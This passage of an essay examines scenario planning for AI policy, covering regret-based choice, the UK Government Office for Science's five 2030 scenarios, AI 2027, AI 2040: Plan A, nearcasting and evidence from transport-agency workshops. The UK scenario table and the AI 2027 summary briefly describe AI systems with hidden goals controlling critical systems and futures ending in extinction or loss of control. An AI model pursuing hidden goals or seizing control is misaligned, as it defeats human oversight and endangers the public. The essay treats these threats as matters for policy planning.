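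This agreement depends on the scores. If the mixed programme were a half-measure that scored only 3 in both futures, each camp would lose more than half of its expected score by accepting it. The mixed programme's largest regret would also rise to 7, worse than the emergency programme's 6. The camps would then have to bargain or go back to arguing about the odds.

They may also disagree about the scores. If the 20% camp thinks the mixed programme would hold back medical research, it might give the programme 1 point in a slow future instead of 6. The camp's expected score for the programme then falls to 2.2, and the camp has no reason to compromise. But very high stakes can produce agreement without compromise. If the emergency programme scored 100 in a fast future, anyone who gave that future more than about a 6% chance would choose the emergency programme.

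Minimising regret also has a flaw, because adding a bad option can change which plan it favours. Suppose someone proposes a reckless plan that scores 14 in a fast future and −30 in a slow one. Neither camp wants it, but it raises the best available score in a fast future, so the mixed programme's largest regret rises to 7. The emergency programme's largest regret stays at 6, so it becomes the new choice. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding bad options to the list.

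### Official sets of scenarios

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* in February 2026. It describes four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 drew on them. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) had earlier written five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, in *Advanced AI*. These range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

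The British government's newest set came out in June 2026. For its predecessor, officials and more than 70 experts had chosen five uncertainties with two extremes each. That gave 32 combinations, which they cut to 13 by removing implausible ones, and the experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps this method but treats the loss of jobs as a sixth uncertainty:

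| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Jobs | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly in junior roles | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn, but many developers compete | Considerable losses | Attacks generally outpace defences |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles | Shared standards prevent most severe misuse |
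| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Large losses among office workers | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so officials can add a policy and ask what it would change. For example, a retraining scheme for junior office workers might be enough in Slow Burn, but it would do little in Take-Off, where AI could also do the jobs people retrained for.

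Officials can use a set of scenarios like this to see that a policy depends on one kind of future, but not to decide how much to spend on the others, because the Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods. Officials who have to divide a budget will use probabilities anyway, and some may give each of the five scenarios a 20% chance. They would then budget as if slow progress were twice as likely as take-off, because two of the scenarios are about slow progress and only one is about take-off.

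The range of scenarios may also be too narrow. In the two slowest, AI still struggles to produce new insights in 2030, yet OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than three months after the scenarios came out. In Take-Off, the fastest, AI surpasses experts from 2029, but by November the AI Futures Project was expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A policy that passes all five tests may therefore fail in a future that some forecasters consider likely.

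### A single story in detail

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* instead follows one chain of events, almost month by month, until it splits into one ending with human extinction and another with an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 podcast summary.

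Readers often mistook the dates in *AI 2027* for its authors' median forecast. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a researcher who mostly agrees with the scenario, explains why the two differ. The scenario's writers repeatedly asked what would most plausibly happen next. This method produces a story with too few disruptions, because wars, scandals and new laws are each unlikely but some of them will happen.

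Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening on time and a 20% chance of taking an extra year. The most likely single sequence has no delays, but its probability is only 11%. The median delay is two years. A story built from the most likely steps therefore tends to place events too early. When the group scored its predictions for 2025, progress had been slower than in its story.

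A detailed story is more useful for testing a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and to keep asking what happens next. Someone who wants America to beat China to AGI would have to say what America should do with a one-year lead. Someone who wants to make AI companies liable for harm would have to explain how liability helps when a company is a few weeks from losing control of its system and a rival is two months behind.

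The group found a flaw in its own plan this way. In its draft, the US and China agreed to pause development, but neither country had the technology to check that the other was complying. The group added a crash programme to develop that technology and also changed its current priorities. This is only one example, and it comes from people promoting the method, but an outsider can follow how writing the story changed the plan.

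The AI Futures Project published the result, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries track down existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones and inspect each other's data centres. In the mid-2030s they pause development once AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use that AI to work out how to align anything stronger.

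Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write Plan A, explains that the story assumes America is wise, while other countries still follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The story can therefore help show whether a deal would hold if America wanted one, but not that America will want one.

Working through the details also revealed a deadline, which a general argument for "slowing down AI" would not have done. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If both estimates are right, the deal has about that long to achieve its purpose.

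Critics have attacked these details. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that somebody may discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspections of giant data centres useless. Others replied that the plan also includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms. The first reader wanted to ban researchers from sharing such discoveries at all, and one of the plan's writers answered that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

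The document is less useful for choosing between plans, because it details how the main plan would address cheating and politics but only sketches the alternatives. One alternative is Plan S, a much longer halt to development. A team member wrote in the discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A", but also that the shorter scenarios have less detail and ambiguous endings.

### Nearcasting

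In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a simpler approach called nearcasting. The planner assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, for example because companies build it soon with current methods, and then asks what people should do. The name comes from nowcasting, which estimates who would win an election if it were held today.

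Karnofsky's nearcast is about an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. He assumes Magma can delay its release by 6 to 24 months to make the system safer without a less careful competitor overtaking it, either because Magma is far ahead or because its rivals are equally cautious. He can then ask which safety measures would be worth the time.

Nearcasting avoids guessing what politics or computers will look like in 2050, and it focuses on the futures in which people would have the least time to prepare. Karnofsky hoped that planners would repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions changed. He claimed little more for it, and expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later.

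Repeating the comparison in late 2026 would mean no longer assuming that a technical lead lets a company safely delay for six months, because OpenAI took only about a week to match Anthropic's record score that November. A company that wanted to delay would need equally cautious rivals, which makes agreements between companies more valuable than they seemed in 2022.

Nearcasting is a reasonable guide to strategy if the world has changed little by the time transformative AI arrives, but a poor one if AI has already changed it a lot. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* contrasts two paths. On the first, AI companies quietly automate their own research, and AGI arrives while governments and other institutions still look much as they do now. On the second, AI transforms the economy first, so by the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a far bigger political issue and governments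 may be struggling to keep up.

### Vivid details and hidden assumptions

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true as written, but often makes it feel more likely. For example, "after a cyberattack blacks out Shanghai, the US and China sign a treaty on AI in 2028" cannot be more probable than "the US and China sign a treaty on AI in 2028", because it requires the blackout as well as the treaty. People may still find the longer version more convincing because it gives a reason for the treaty. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

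The AI Futures Project accepts that writing a scenario in great detail can lead its writers to overestimate its likelihood. It recommends writing several stories with different starting points, asking outsiders to look for gaps, and choosing policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. These precautions are sensible, but writing several stories does not help a reader who has seen only the most famous one.

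Scenario planners also build assumptions into the variables they choose. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, but admits that this may be wrong if laws, costs or distrust slow adoption. A set of scenarios built on that assumption leaves out any future in which AI surpasses experts but few organisations use it, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this to last for years.

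*AI 2040* considers many political developments, but one reader complained that it also leaves something out: the American government might take over the AI companies, which the reader thought was legal and might be popular with voters. Planners cannot include everything, so the best remedy is probably to let opponents choose some of the variables. If sceptics and people worried about AI each had to contribute two scenarios, neither side could leave out the futures it found inconvenient.

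### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Scenario planning has a long history, but there is little evidence that it works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most writers on the subject assert that it works but rarely provide robust evidence. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that there are at least 23 ways of creating scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them.

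Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. In one, business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests less confidence. In another, psychology students became more confident. In the third, scenarios made participants less sensitive to how a question was framed, and the participants said their decisions had improved. A field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but this may be because successful companies have more time for planning.

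Phadnis and colleagues then ran three workshops at American transport agencies. The participants, mostly executives and government planners, judged investments such as roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They did this before seeing any scenario, and again after comparing how the investments fared in three or four scenarios. In two of the workshops, they also did it after spending a morning on a single scenario.

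In the second workshop, 69% of judgements changed after the experts had seen all the scenarios, although their average confidence stayed at 81%. Experts who saw a single scenario tended to shift towards investments that were useful in it. When they changed their view of such an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all investments. Experts who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely as average to change their view.

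If officials respond as the transport experts did, those who read only one vivid scenario, such as *AI 2027*, will drift towards policies that suit it, whether or not it is likely. Seeing several scenarios had a more useful effect in the third workshop. The share of recommendations for committing to specific projects, the least flexible kind of investment, fell from 65% to 50%, and support for more flexible options rose.

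The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion with colleagues might have had similar effects without any scenarios. The results also show that participants' judgements changed, but not whether they improved. Flexibility helps a planner who will have time to adjust, but one who waits for more information about AI may miss the chance to act.

Researchers disagree about whether the method works through a bias. Paul Schoemaker, who ran the experiment with business students, suggested that vivid scenarios counteract overconfidence through the conjunction fallacy. A manager who is too sure of one future may take others more seriously after reading about them in detail, even though the detail doesn't make them more likely. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) doubt this in a reply also titled *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, partly because the transport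 workshops did not reproduce the fall in confidence. Schoemaker objected that the studies had used different procedures.

Derbyshire and his colleagues still defend scenario planning, arguing that ordinary forecasting methods require a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. They also argue that decades of demand suggest scenario planning is more than a fad. The first argument explains why planners need something other than probabilities, but it does not show that scenarios meet that need. Demand is weak evidence because an organisation that uses scenarios never sees how it would have done without them.

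Experiments are hard to run because every organisation is different and its plans may take decades to succeed or fail, but AI policy could allow a faster test. The Government Office for Science already helps departments use its scenarios, and it could choose at random which policy teams receive them first. After a surprise such as the Navier–Stokes solution, outside reviewers who don't know which teams had used the scenarios could count how many of each group's plans needed rewriting. At the current pace of AI, the first results might arrive within a year or two, whereas the transport experts were planning 30 years ahead.
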